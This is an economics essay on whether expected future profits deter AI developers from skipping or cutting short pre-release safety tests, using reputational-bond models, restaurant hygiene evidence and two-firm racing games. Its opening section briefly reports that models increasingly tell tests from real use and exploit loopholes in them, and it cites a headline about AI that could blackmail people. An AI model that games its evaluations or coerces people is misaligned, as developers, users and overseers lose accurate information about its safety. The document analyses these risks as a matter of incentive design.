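# Whether future revenue deters AI developers from skipping safety tests before release

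## What safety testing before release is, and why future revenue might protect it

Pre-deployment safety testing means the checks that an AI developer runs before releasing a model to find out whether it has dangerous capabilities, how people could misuse it, and whether it does things its makers never intended. The term also covers acting on the results, because tests protect people only if they change what the developer does. Governments mostly let developers decide how much to test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, found that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices.

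Testing uses staff, computing power and time. A developer that skips it saves these resources and gets to market sooner. Economists have a standard explanation for why it might test anyway: a company that expects to sell AI for years could lose future profits if customers find out that it sold them a bad product. Economists call these profits a reputational bond, because the seller forfeits them if it is caught behaving badly. Regulators, investors, board members and large customers all care whether the bond is large enough to keep a particular developer careful. It may be large enough for some developers and some kinds of failure but not others.

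### What developers test for

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Twelve AI developers had published safety policies by December 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the policies name biological or chemical weapons as a risk (Cohere's is the exception), and eleven name cyberattacks. Six cover AI that speeds up AI research. A few, including Google DeepMind's and xAI's, also cover models that escape human control or work against their developer's aims. Some companies look at more ordinary harms too. For example, Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* include work on discrimination, child safety and election integrity.

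A test for a dangerous capability usually starts from a threshold. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" on biology if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Testers then try to get the model to do the dangerous thing. They have to try hard, because a weak attempt can make a capable model look harmless. In some tests, the model answers a set of questions and testers score its answers against experts' answers. Others are uplift trials, in which novices attempt a task with the model's help and testers measure how much it helped. To check whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, could help with biological weapons, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. The last step is to compare the results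 with the threshold. OpenAI's policy forbids releasing a "High" model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, nine specify when tests must happen, and only seven commit the developer to drawing out the model's full capability in testing. A company under one of the other five could run a weak test and still comply with its policy.

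Even an honest test can miss problems, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers may also run short of time. Anthropic, which filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, warned investors that new models could arrive so quickly that it may not have time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

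### Who tests, what it costs, and what happens after a bad result

The developer's own employees do most of the testing. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which attacks the company's own models, analyses how the model could help a cyberattacker, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an article for investors by a specialist in AI risk and standards. Developers also bring in outsiders. For instance, biologists help write the questions on weapons, and Anthropic has promised to take in embedded evaluators, who are employed by a third party but work inside the company.

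The staff cost is therefore the pay of some scarce specialists. The computing cost comes from running the model through thousands of attempts on chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. Delay is harder to price. Sharma suggests that before approving any launch, a board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day postponement, working out which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe customers, and what would happen to cash, its forecasts to investors and executives' pay. He offers the 90 days as a stress test and doesn't claim that safety delays typically last that long. He gives no dollar figures, and the cost would differ greatly between a company with a year's cash and one that has promised to deliver the model to customers next week.

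A developer that gets a bad test result can fix the problem by retraining the model or adding safeguards. It can also restrict the model to selected users or switch off some functions, postpone the release, or release the model anyway. Real decisions often combine these options. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Testing worked more or less as intended in these cases, because ambiguous results led the companies to change what they released.

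Finding a problem after release also costs money. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that some capabilities may be discovered only after release, and that it might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". So a developer has a reason to test even if no customer ever hears of the fault, just as a carmaker would rather find a bad brake at the factory than pay for a recall.

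### Three ways to skip

Skipping safety tests can mean not running them, cutting them short, or releasing a model despite poor results. These choices save the developer different things and leave different evidence.

A developer that omits a test saves its whole cost, but an outsider has a fair chance of noticing by comparing the tests that the developer's policy promises with the results that it publishes. Cutting tests short saves mainly time and is harder to detect, because the published report still has sections on biology and cyberattacks. An outsider could tell only from the dates, the hours of work and the number of attempts, which a developer needn't publish.

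A developer that releases despite the results avoids a delay but saves nothing on testing, because it has already paid for the tests. It also knows about the danger, which makes this the worst of the three if things go wrong. Any evidence would be in internal records. Sharma wants boards to require a record, made before release, of who decided on any override and why.

Anthropic's policy creates a borderline case by allowing the company to proceed partly on the ground that its model adds relatively little to the risk other companies' models already pose. If a decision relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to elect most of the board, must approve the risk report. The argument may be sound, because holding back one model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But every developer in a race can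 make the same argument at the same time. If a developer releases a model on this basis without fixing or restricting anything, the release is hard to distinguish from one made despite the test results.

### The restaurant and its regulars

A restaurant that depends on regular customers has a reason to keep its kitchen clean, because a regular who falls ill stops coming and tells the neighbours. A restaurant next to a coach park has less to lose, because its customers will never return however good the meal was.

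Jin and Leslie, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, tested this idea on 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles. County inspectors had long scored kitchens out of 100, but before 1998 few diners saw the scores. The inspectors could not issue fines, and they could close a kitchen only in extreme cases, usually for a few days. In January 1998, after a television exposé, the county began giving restaurants letter grades to display in their windows. This let Jin and Leslie compare kitchens that had only their reputations to keep them clean with the same kitchens after passers-by could see their grades.

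Reputation did matter. Chains, whose customers can carry a bad experience in one branch over to all the others, had cleaner kitchens than independents before the grades came in. How often customers in a district came back also affected how strong the incentive was. Yet about three-quarters of restaurants fell short of an A before the grades. The average score then rose from about 77 to about 90. (Not all of that is cleaner kitchens. The county had stopped inspectors from deducting up to 25 points for their overall impression in mid-1997, which lifts the later scores by itself. Jin and Leslie allow for this in their analysis and still find a significant improvement.)

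Before the hygiene grades, franchised Burger King branches scored 4.89 points below company-owned ones. Afterwards the gap was 0.1. Jin and Leslie's explanation is that a franchisee keeps the profit from his own branch, while the whole chain shares the damage to its name. This carries over fairly well to AI developers, because their managers have targets that depend on this quarter's launch, but the company bears the loss if its reputation suffers.

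Jin and Leslie also point out that customers generally never learn whether the firm made the effort unless something goes wrong. Similarly, skipping a safety test usually has no visible consequence, so customers can't distinguish a developer that skipped the test from one that ran it.

### What customers can learn, and who gets hurt

The restaurant example works because diners find out the quality of what they bought. Economists call a product an experience good if buyers learn its quality by using it. An AI coding assistant is mostly an experience good. If it writes programs that crash, the customer finds out within a week or so and can cancel.

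A credence good is one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Vitamin supplements are a common example, because a person who takes them and feels fine might have felt fine anyway. Anthropic concedes that regular use of its products could have effects on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" that are not yet fully understood, as The New Republic reports. If the company cannot tell what these effects are, someone who chats with the model every evening can't either, and so has no grounds for switching to a competitor.

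The same model can be an experience good in one respect and a credence good in another. A bank that uses a model to write software quickly learns how good the software is, but it will never learn from its own use whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen. The dangerous-capability tests in the safety policies mostly cover things that customers can't learn from use, which is a problem for the idea that customers will enforce those tests.

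Third-party harm is harm to people who neither buy from the developer nor invest in it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital that has never bought any AI. The hospital and its patients have no subscription to cancel. Anthropic lists bodily injury, property damage and the release of hazardous substances among the harms its software agents might cause, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Such a release would reach people living nearby.

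Present value is what future money is worth today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 million due in one year is worth about $91 million now, and $100 million due in ten years is worth about $39 million. A hypothetical AI developer expects to earn $1 billion a year indefinitely, beyond what its chips and staff would earn in some other use. Only that excess counts, because a firm that could make the same money elsewhere loses little when its customers leave. At 10%, those future profits are worth $10 billion today. If the developer's managers discount at 25%, because they are impatient or doubt that the company will last, the same profits are worth $4 billion, so the developer has less than half as much to lose if its customers leave.

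### Two claims about the incentive

Some people argue that developers will test their models because customers prefer safe suppliers. Businesses give AI agents access to their code, records and payment systems, so they have good reason to avoid a supplier whose agents cause damage. Rolfes, the analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, expects a failure to lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployment or damage to enterprise trust, and notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. Relying on a few large customers can increase the risk. Two customers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic, and losing even one would hurt. Developers do sometimes give up money to be cautious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a critic with a list of costly steps that included delaying the company's Mythos model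 and filtering biology requests very aggressively. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on that exchange, accepts that these steps cost the company a lot, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled it to take several of them. A costly delay is therefore decent evidence that a developer will give up revenue, but weaker evidence that it did so out of fear for its reputation.

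Others think the incentive fails because of competition and because developers don't pay for all the harm they cause. A developer that waits three months may lose customers to a rival that didn't, and that loss is more certain than a safety failure. The critic also lists the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which drops the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads the company's filing as an offer to slow down only if the whole industry does. If a model helps somebody attack a water system, most of the damage falls on people who were never the developer's customers, and the developer doesn't pay for it unless a court or regulator makes it.

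These two claims conflict less than their supporters suppose, because the supporters tend to have different failures in mind. If an agent wipes a customer's database, the customer notices and traces the failure to the developer, so the threat of losing future revenue has a good chance of working. If a model helps someone make a weapon, that help may be hard to trace and mostly hurts people who aren't the developer's customers, so the threat is probably weaker. The Los Angeles kitchens fit this reading, since reputation kept some of them clean but most were still below an A.

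To judge a particular developer, one needs estimates of the following:

1. How far testing lowers the probability of a serious failure (the effect of testing, *q*). Without some effect there is nothing for the bond to protect.
2. What the developer gains from skipping (*S*), which is the testing cost it saves plus the extra profit from releasing sooner. Press reports of shortened testing bear on this.
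3. The future profits at stake (*V*), in present value.
4. The share of those profits that the developer loses when a failure comes to light and people trace it back (*L*).
5. The chance that anyone notices the failure and does trace it (the detection probability, *d*).
6. How much of the harm falls on people who are not customers.
7. The compensation and fines that the developer expects to pay for each failure (*D*), and how far audits, insurance or a bond in actual cash could raise the price of skipping.

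## Writing down when testing pays

A developer deciding whether to test a model faces much the same choice as a seller deciding whether to sell shoddy goods at the price of good ones. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the seller will choose not to cheat. They deliberately left out the courts, so that only the loss of future business could hold a seller to its promises, and they assumed that managers want money and don't value honesty for its own sake. The product in their model is an experience good, which means buyers learn its quality only after buying it. Buyers also tell one another what they find, so a seller that cheats one customer can never again charge anyone the price of good quality.

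### The price that keeps a seller honest

*Reputational Economies of Scale* (Klerman, 2018) sets out the simplest version of the arithmetic. Suppose a good heater costs $100 to make and, for simplicity, a bad one costs nothing. Customers pay at the end of each year, and the interest rate is 10%.

In an ordinary competitive market, rivals push the price down to cost, which is $100 here, so a seller of good heaters makes no profit. If it switches to bad ones, it collects $100 per heater at the end of the first year, worth about $91 today, and nothing after that because its customers have left. It switches even if word of mouth is perfect, because it had no future profit to lose.

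At a price of $110, the honest seller earns $10 per heater every year, which is worth $100 today at a 10% discount rate. A cheat collects $110 once, at the end of the year, which is also worth $100 today. The seller is therefore indifferent between honesty and cheating at $110 and prefers honesty at any higher price. At $120, honesty is worth $200 and cheating about $109.

The rule behind these sums is that a seller keeps quality up only if the present value of the profits it would lose exceeds its one-time gain from cheating. Price therefore has to stay above cost. In the heater market it has to be at least the cost of a good heater multiplied by one plus the interest rate. The number of heaters sold makes no difference, because a seller with twice as many customers has twice as much to lose but also cheats twice as many people. (Klerman's own argument is that size matters again once buyers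 notice cheating only some of the time.)

Klein and Leffler's version is more general. Bad goods are cheaper to make, so a seller that cheats will also produce more of them before its customers notice. The seller stays honest as long as its profit from a year of cheating is less than (1 + *r*)/*r* times its yearly profit from honesty, where *r* is the interest rate. That multiple is 11 at 10% interest and 21 at 5%. They show that there is normally a price high enough to keep the seller honest, unless cheating lets it expand its output enormously at almost no cost. Money is their example of a good for which the mechanism fails, because printing another banknote costs almost nothing. Serving an extra user of an AI model may be cheap too, but skipping a safety test doesn't make it any cheaper, so this problem is less of a worry for testing.

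### Why new competitors do not remove the premium

New firms can't undercut the old ones in this market, even though a profit of $10 on every heater should attract them. Buyers know that a seller charging $105 would do better by cheating, so they assume that a $105 heater is bad and refuse to buy it.

According to Klein and Leffler, firms compete instead by spending on things they could not resell if customers left, such as a logo, an expensive sign, advertising, or carpet cut to fit one shop. New firms keep entering until this spending uses up the value of the future premiums. If setting up a heater brand costs $1 million and a normal return is 10% a year, a firm has to earn $100,000 a year in premiums, which means selling 10,000 heaters at a premium of $10 each.

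Such a firm makes no more than a normal return over its whole life. But once it has paid for its brand, it has a great deal to lose, because it recovers that money only if the premiums keep coming. Klein and Leffler compare the brand to collateral. A delivery van is poor collateral because a seller that has cheated can still sell it. Specialised machinery is better if it is hard to resell. Klein and Leffler also describe franchisers that own the land under each outlet and lease it to the franchisee, who would lose the fittings he paid for if evicted.

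An AI developer that hasn't yet earned back what it spent may still have a large reputational bond, because the bond depends on future profits. Assets that other companies would readily rent, which probably include most of its chips, add little to the bond.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains the premium from the newcomer's side. The derivation is in an earlier version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. Nobody trusts a new firm, so at first it has to sell good products at the price of bad ones. In the heater market, the newcomer gives away its first year's heaters and loses $100 on each. After that it earns $10 a year on each, a 10% return on the loss. Established firms would profit by cheating and leaving if the premium were smaller, and newcomers would keep entering the market if it were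 larger. Only a price of $110 prevents both, and it is the same price as before.

Shapiro warned that, because of this, people who evaluate profits in consumer goods industries can mistake a good reputation for market power. A company's profits may look high relative to the assets in its accounts when it is earning an ordinary return on its reputation, which the accounts leave out. He also showed that a minimum quality standard lowers the premium. If inspectors keep out any heater that costs less than $40 to make, a seller who cheats can save only $60, so a price of $106 is enough to keep sellers honest.

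### Adapting the condition to testing

In the heater market, cheating is always discovered and an honest seller never has a failure. With safety testing, a developer that skips a test will usually go undetected, and one that tests thoroughly may still release an AI model that fails. Klerman acknowledges the same gap in his own model and suggests that a more realistic one would treat care as lowering the chance of a bad product without removing it.

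MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, defines quality as the probability of a good outcome. His example is a lorry-load of fresh fruit that arrives in poor condition because the cooling unit broke down, although the seller had done everything it should. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied buyers who can judge quality only imperfectly even after use. He found that better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. So reputation can reward care even when care sometimes fails, because care makes a good outcome more likely.

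Suppose a model has a 3% chance of a serious failure if the developer skips the tests and a 1% chance if it runs them and acts on the results. The effect of testing, *q*, is then 2 percentage points. Each failure costs the developer *X* on average. The developer expects to lose 3% of *X* if it skips the tests, while if it runs them it gives up the gain from skipping, *S*, and still expects to lose 1% of *X*. Testing is therefore the better choice when *S* is no more than 2% of *X*.

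The amount *X* has two parts. One is lost business, which is the detection probability (*d*) times the share lost (*L*) times the future profits at stake (*V*). The other is damages, *D*. Put together, the developer tests if

*S* ≤ *q*(*dLV* + *D*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Testing costs saved by skipping, plus extra profit from releasing sooner | $60 million |
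| *q* | How far testing lowers the probability of a serious failure | 2% |
| *d* | Chance that a failure is noticed and traced to the developer | 0.5 |
| *L* | Share of future profits lost after a traced failure | 20% |
| *V* | Present value of future profits at stake | $50 billion |
| *D* | Compensation and fines expected for each failure | $0 |

*S* covers a single release. Part of it hardly depends on the developer's size, because running biology tests costs about the same whether a million people will use the model or a hundred million. Since *V* grows with size, large developers have a stronger reason to test than small ones, although the profit from releasing early also grows with size, which offsets some of the difference.

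*D* is an average over all failures, including the ones for which nobody sues, so the formula doesn't multiply it by *d*.

*q* depends on what the developer does with the test results. If the managers have already decided to release the model whatever the tests show, *q* is zero, and by this calculation testing would waste money.

*V* depends on how long the business lasts:

*V* = yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly chance that the business ends or a rival displaces it)

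Take a developer that makes $10 billion a year beyond what its assets would earn elsewhere, with an interest rate of 10% and a 10% chance each year that a rival displaces it. The first year's profit arrives at the end of the year and is worth $9.1 billion today. The second year's is worth $7.4 billion, because it comes later and there is only a 90% chance that it comes at all. The third year's is worth $6.1 billion. The whole series adds up to $50 billion, which is also what the formula gives: $10 billion divided by 0.2. Without the risk of displacement it would be $100 billion. So a 10% yearly chance of losing the business reduces the bond exactly as much as a rise in the interest rate from 10% to 20%. (Klerman uses the same formula for the income of a cheat, which also has some chance of stopping each year.)

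The formula treats yearly profit as constant. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm with growing sales has more to lose, and so needs a smaller premium to stay honest. $50 billion would be too low for a developer that expects to grow quickly.

### The base case

This developer and its figures are invented, with round numbers to keep the sums simple. A traced failure would cost it 20% of $50 billion, which is $10 billion. Only half of its failures are traced, so the average failure costs it $5 billion. Testing lowers the chance of a failure by 2 percentage points, which saves it an expected $100 million. It would gain $60 million by skipping the tests, so it runs them and is $40 million better off.

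The developer has $50 billion of future profits, but the deterrent against skipping tests on this model is worth only $100 million, or 0.2% of that. An executive who says the company would never risk a $50 billion business to save $60 million is leaving out three of the numbers in this calculation.

The same bond is much stronger once a test has found a problem. Suppose the tests show that the model has a 30% chance of a serious failure if released as it is, and 5% after a fix that takes a month. Fixing the model lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, which is worth $1.25 billion to the developer. Releasing it without the fix would make sense only if the month's delay cost more than that. Future revenue therefore deters developers from ignoring a bad result more than it deters them from skipping the tests, as long as the people who decide on the release believe the result.

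The condition also assumes that customers react the same way whether or not the developer had tested. They might be more forgiving of one that had. If a traced failure cost a developer 10% of its future profits when it had tested and 20% when it had not, the financial incentive to test would rise from $100 million to $125 million. This works only if someone finds out afterwards which tests the developer ran and customers believe the findings.

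It is hard to say how close real developers come to these numbers. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market to draw on. It said firms were likely to underinvest, because theory and evidence from other industries suggest that firms do so in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs and low marginal costs. It also said that the risk to a company's reputation might give it stronger incentives than short-term competition alone would imply. Both can be right, since competition mostly affects *S* and *V* while reputation affects *d* and *L*.

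### What the condition takes for granted

The example assumes that buyers learn about bad quality, that the buyers are the people who suffer from it, that the developer expects to survive, and that it estimates *q* correctly. The developer tests because all four assumptions hold.

**Buyers learn about bad quality.** In *Causes and Consequences of Price Premiums*, a critique of Klein and Leffler's model, Rao and Monroe (1996) note that a price premium doesn't ensure the quality of credence goods, because a seller can take the extra money and supply a bad product without buyers finding out. They also doubt that a seller can deceive buyers only once, since most sellers can find new customers who haven't heard about the deception.

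Delay also weakens the incentive to be honest. In Shapiro's model, if buyers take three years to discover that their heaters are bad, the price that keeps the seller honest rises from $110 to about $133. Shapiro had argued in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) that reputation can work only imperfectly because the reward for quality always comes late.

Two recent models examine how AI users might learn which developers are safe. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) simulated developers and users who copy strategies that work for others. Some users rely on a news outlet to tell them which developers are safe. The outlet sometimes clears an unsafe developer and sometimes condemns a safe one, and both mistakes weaken the incentive to be safe. If every user follows an outlet that is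 right 90% of the time, safety pays in the model as long as it costs less than 80% of what the developer earns from a user. At 60% accuracy, the limit falls to 20%. At 50%, the outlet is no better than chance, and developers have no reason to pay for safety. In the simulations, safe development also collapsed when good reporting cost users too much.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide how often to check on a developer. A user who always checks leaves an unsafe product after one round, so the developer earns only one round of revenue from them. But checking has a cost, so when most products are safe, users who don't check do slightly better than those who do. If everyone stops checking, unsafe products become profitable again. In the model, AI stayed both safe and widely used only when penalties exceeded the extra cost of safety and users could still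 afford to check occasionally. This is a problem for the reputational bond, because a long run of good behaviour gives customers a reason to stop watching.

**The buyers are the people who suffer.** The hospital that never bought any AI can't stop buying it, so harm of that kind lowers *L*. The victim may also be a customer of another company that uses the developer's AI. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the traveller blames the agency, and Tsoy assumes that the supplier's reputation doesn't suffer. The supplier still has some reason to invest in safety, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model, but it collects only part of the benefit and so may invest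 too little. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors like this one and leaves out catastrophes.

**The developer expects to survive.** A yearly chance of going out of business reduces *V* but doesn't eliminate it. A closing date that everyone knows is much worse. In its last year, a seller has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers who foresee this won't pay for quality that year. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler conclude that no premium could keep such a seller honest. This problem doesn't arise if nobody knows the date, which is usually the case.

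Rao and Monroe add that the premium has to be spread over many purchases, because a seller that receives all of it with the first sale has no reason to behave well afterwards. By the same logic, a large customer that pays an AI developer three years in advance loses much of its leverage over the developer unless the contract allows a refund.

The first three assumptions are about the market, but the fourth, that the developer estimates *q* correctly, is about what its managers believe.

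### When a developer thinks its model is already safe

In the base case, testing pays as long as *q* is at least 1.2%, since 1.2% of $5 billion is $60 million. The true *q* is 2%. Suppose the managers are proud of their model and put the chance of a serious failure at 0.7% without testing and 0.2% with it. Their *q* is 0.5%, so they expect testing to save them only $25 million. The bond is large enough to make testing pay, but because the managers underestimate *q*, they skip the tests to gain $60 million and unknowingly expose the company to $100 million of extra expected losses.

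Developers learn slowly from experience that this is a mistake. If each release had a 3% chance of serious failure, a developer that skipped its tests on twenty releases would have a 54% chance of seeing no serious failures. A developer that saw none would probably conclude that the tests had never been needed.

The best way to find out how dangerous a model is is to test it. Before the tests, managers have to rely on earlier models and the opinions of the people who built this one. Earlier models are a poor guide if the new one can do things they could not, and its builders may have their own reasons to want it released.

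A bigger bond does little to deter managers who are confident enough that nothing will go wrong. Suppose they believe that testing would lower the risk of failure by only 0.1 percentage points. Even if they were certain that any failure would be traced to them and would drive away all their customers, they would expect to lose $50 million by skipping the test, less than the $60 million they would gain. Future revenue therefore cannot deter them. A penalty for skipping the test, owed whether or not anything goes wrong, would still give them a reason to run it.

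## Estimating what a developer gains by releasing sooner

In the base case, the developer gains $60 million by skipping tests. Suppose this comes from releasing two weeks sooner, at $30 million a week. The bond is worth $100 million, so it outweighs the gain only if the tests would delay the release by less than about 3.3 weeks. If they would delay it by a month, the same developer would skip them.

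### What a week of delay costs

A week's delay costs the developer only the difference between what the new model would have earned and what the old one earns, because the old model stays on sale. The developer in the example makes $10 billion a year in profit, or about $192 million a week, so a loss of $30 million a week implies that the new model would raise profit by about 16%. This estimate assumes that the staff and computing costs of the tests are small. A developer that released its last model a month ago probably loses less by waiting than one whose customers are already leaving for a rival's newer model.

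Only the weeks in which the release is waiting for the tests count toward *S*. Tests that run while engineers are still finishing the product cost money but don't delay the release. Someone estimating *S* should therefore compare the release dates with and without the tests, rather than add up the weeks the testers worked.

Sharma wants boards to model a 90-day delay, which would cost this developer about $386 million at $30 million a week. Testing would have to lower the chance of a serious failure by 7.7 percentage points to justify that cost.

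There are few public figures on how much computing safety work uses. One is for OpenAI's monitoring of models during training and internal use, which the company expanded in August 2026. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Such monitoring is not quite the same as testing before release, but the figure suggests that safety work can use a noticeable share of a company's chips.

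The first week of testing may also find more problems than the second. An extra week pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of failure by at least 0.6 percentage points, since 0.6% of $5 billion is $30 million. If the first week lowers it by 1.5 points and the second by 0.5, two weeks of testing are worth $100 million and cost $60 million, so they are better than no testing. But the second week is worth only $25 million and costs $30 million, so the developer does best to stop after one. The bond then deters the developer from skipping the tests but not from cutting them short.

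### When early release wins a lasting share

The calculation so far includes only the extra profit that a late developer loses during the weeks it waits, but the developer may also lose customers permanently. Economists call the lasting market share or profit that a firm gains by releasing before its rivals a first-mover advantage. If skipping the tests secures a lasting 0.5% of the developer's $50 billion in future profits, by taking customers from a rival or keeping those a rival would have taken, the advantage is worth $250 million. *S* then rises from $60 million to $310 million, and a bond of $100 million no longer deters the developer.

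A bigger business doesn't fix this. Call the short-run savings *s* and the share of future profits that early release wins *m*, so that *S* = *s* + *mV*. With damages still at zero, the developer tests if

*s* + *mV* ≤ *qdLV*

Dividing both sides by *V* gives

*s*/*V* + *m* ≤ *qdL*

If the short-run savings are small compared with *V*, the first term is close to zero and the developer tests only if *m* is below *q* × *d* × *L*. In the example, that threshold is 2% × 0.5 × 20%, or 0.2%. *V* cancels out because the gain from releasing early and the loss from a failure are both shares of the same future profits.

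With *m* at 0.5%, making the company more valuable only widens the gap:

| Future profits at stake (*V*) | Value of the bond | Gain from skipping (*S*) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $100 million | $310 million | $210 million |
| $100 billion | $200 million | $560 million | $360 million |
| $500 billion | $1 billion | $2.56 billion | $1.56 billion |

An investor who hears that a company is too valuable to take risks should ask how much of that value the company could gain from its next release.

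Larger future profits do help deter a developer from skipping tests when *m* is below the limit. If early release wins only 0.1%, the developer in the example skips the tests when *V* is $50 billion, because it gains $110 million and the bond is worth $100 million. The developer runs the tests once *V* passes $60 billion. Damages don't cancel in the same way, but a fixed amount of damages matters less as *V* grows.

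Estimating *m* is hard because it depends on how long a lead lasts. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why a lead might last. Users' prompts and corrections supply data for improving the model. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers also find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits and become part of their work. The advantage from user data may be weak, however. The paper cites other economists who argue that this advantage is smaller when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops improving a model much.

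Even a short lead can be worth a lot. If early release raises profit by 5% for six months and the customers then drift back, the developer gains about $250 million, the same as from a permanent 0.5% increase. However, *V* cancels only partly here. The six-month gain is larger if *V* is large because the company earns more each year, but not if *V* is large because the business will last longer, in which case the bond deters more strongly.

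Spending on safety also depends on how close the rivals are. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarizes a model built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, reports that developers spend more on safety when one of them has an overwhelming lead than when they are evenly matched. Safety can be worst when one is slightly ahead, because those just behind may give up safety to catch up.

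### Two firms deciding when to release

Each developer's best release date depends on what its rivals do. Choi and colleagues model this with two identical firms and two periods. Each firm has an AI model that may be unsafe, and can release it in the first period or wait. A safe model earns a profit in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one always causes a catastrophe in the period when the firm releases it. The firm is then liable for part of the harm and withdraws the model.

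A firm that waits spends the first period on beta tests, which never flag a safe model as unsafe but catch an unsafe one only some of the time. Releasing the model always reveals whether it is safe, so early release is also a test, but one that exposes the public to any harm the model causes.

In an invented example with two periods that count equally, a firm earns $1 billion a period from a safe model and would owe $10 billion for a catastrophe. There is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. If the firm releases at once, it has a 90% chance of earning $2 billion and a 10% chance of losing $10 billion, which is worth $800 million on average. If it waits and its tests are perfect, it has a 90% chance of earning $1 billion in the second period, which is worth $900 million, so it waits. If its tests catch fewer than 90% of unsafe models, it does better to release at once. More generally, Choi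 and colleagues show that when the periods count equally, tests that catch fewer than half of unsafe models never affect a single firm's decision. The firm either releases at once or never releases.

Now add a second firm. Both have perfect tests, and their models are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. If both firms are in the market, they split the profits and the liability equally, except that a firm that released a period earlier keeps 65% of the second-period market. One firm's expected profit is then:

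| | Rival waits and tests | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits and tests | $450 million | $315 million |
| Firm releases at once | $485 million | $400 million |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more by releasing at once. The same is true for the rival, so both release untested models and earn $400 million each, when they could have earned $450 million if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and it happens even though both firms have tests that would catch every unsafe model.

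The result depends heavily on the size of the head start. If the first firm keeps only 60% of the market, releasing alone earns $440 million, less than waiting would, so a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. But a firm that expects its rival to release earns $400 million by releasing too and $360 million by waiting. Either both firms waiting or both releasing can therefore persist, depending on what each firm expects. Choi and colleagues attribute the bad outcome, in which both release, to fear of missing out. If the first firm keeps only 55% of the market, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so neither firm releases early.

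Developers are more likely to race when they use similar technology. A head start is worth most when both models turn out to be safe, because the early firm has a rival to keep out only in that case. If developers use the same methods, their models are more likely to be both safe or both unsafe. Choi and colleagues think this describes AI quite well, since developers now build their systems in much the same way.

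Competition can also make firms too slow to release. Suppose the tests catch only 80% of unsafe models and the early firm keeps 55% of the market. If one firm releases, the other can watch what happens and learn for certain whether its own model is safe. The firm that releases earns $395 million and the one that watches earns $405 million, so each would rather the other went first. If the chance that the models are unsafe rises to 12%, neither will go first, even though together they would earn $560 million if one did and $448 million if both waited. An outsider could mistake the delay for concern about safety.

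In the model, the typical problem changes from racing to waiting too long as the danger rises, and at very high risk no firm releases early, with or without a competitor. Better tests don't reliably prevent a race because, although they make waiting safer, they also reduce what a firm can learn by letting its rival release first.

Choi and colleagues also ask how much a firm should pay for a catastrophe. Making it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious, because it doesn't receive all the benefit of a safe model either. For a single firm, they find that private and social incentives match when

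liability = harm to society / (1 + customers' benefit per dollar of profit)

If customers gain $1 for every $1 of profit and a catastrophe does $20 billion of harm, the right liability for a single firm is $10 billion. The example uses that figure, yet the two firms with a 65% head start still race. Liability that is right for one firm may therefore be too low to stop two from racing. For this reason, Choi and colleagues recommend reducing first-mover advantages, encouraging more varied technology and, where those measures aren't enough, regulating releases directly.

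Future revenue is mainly a prize in this model, because an unsafe AI system has no future sales to lose and the firm has no other products whose customers might leave. Real developers do have such products. If a catastrophe also cost each firm in the example $2 billion in business elsewhere, the total of $12 billion would be enough to make both wait. The reputational bond can therefore stop a race, but only if it is large relative to the head start.

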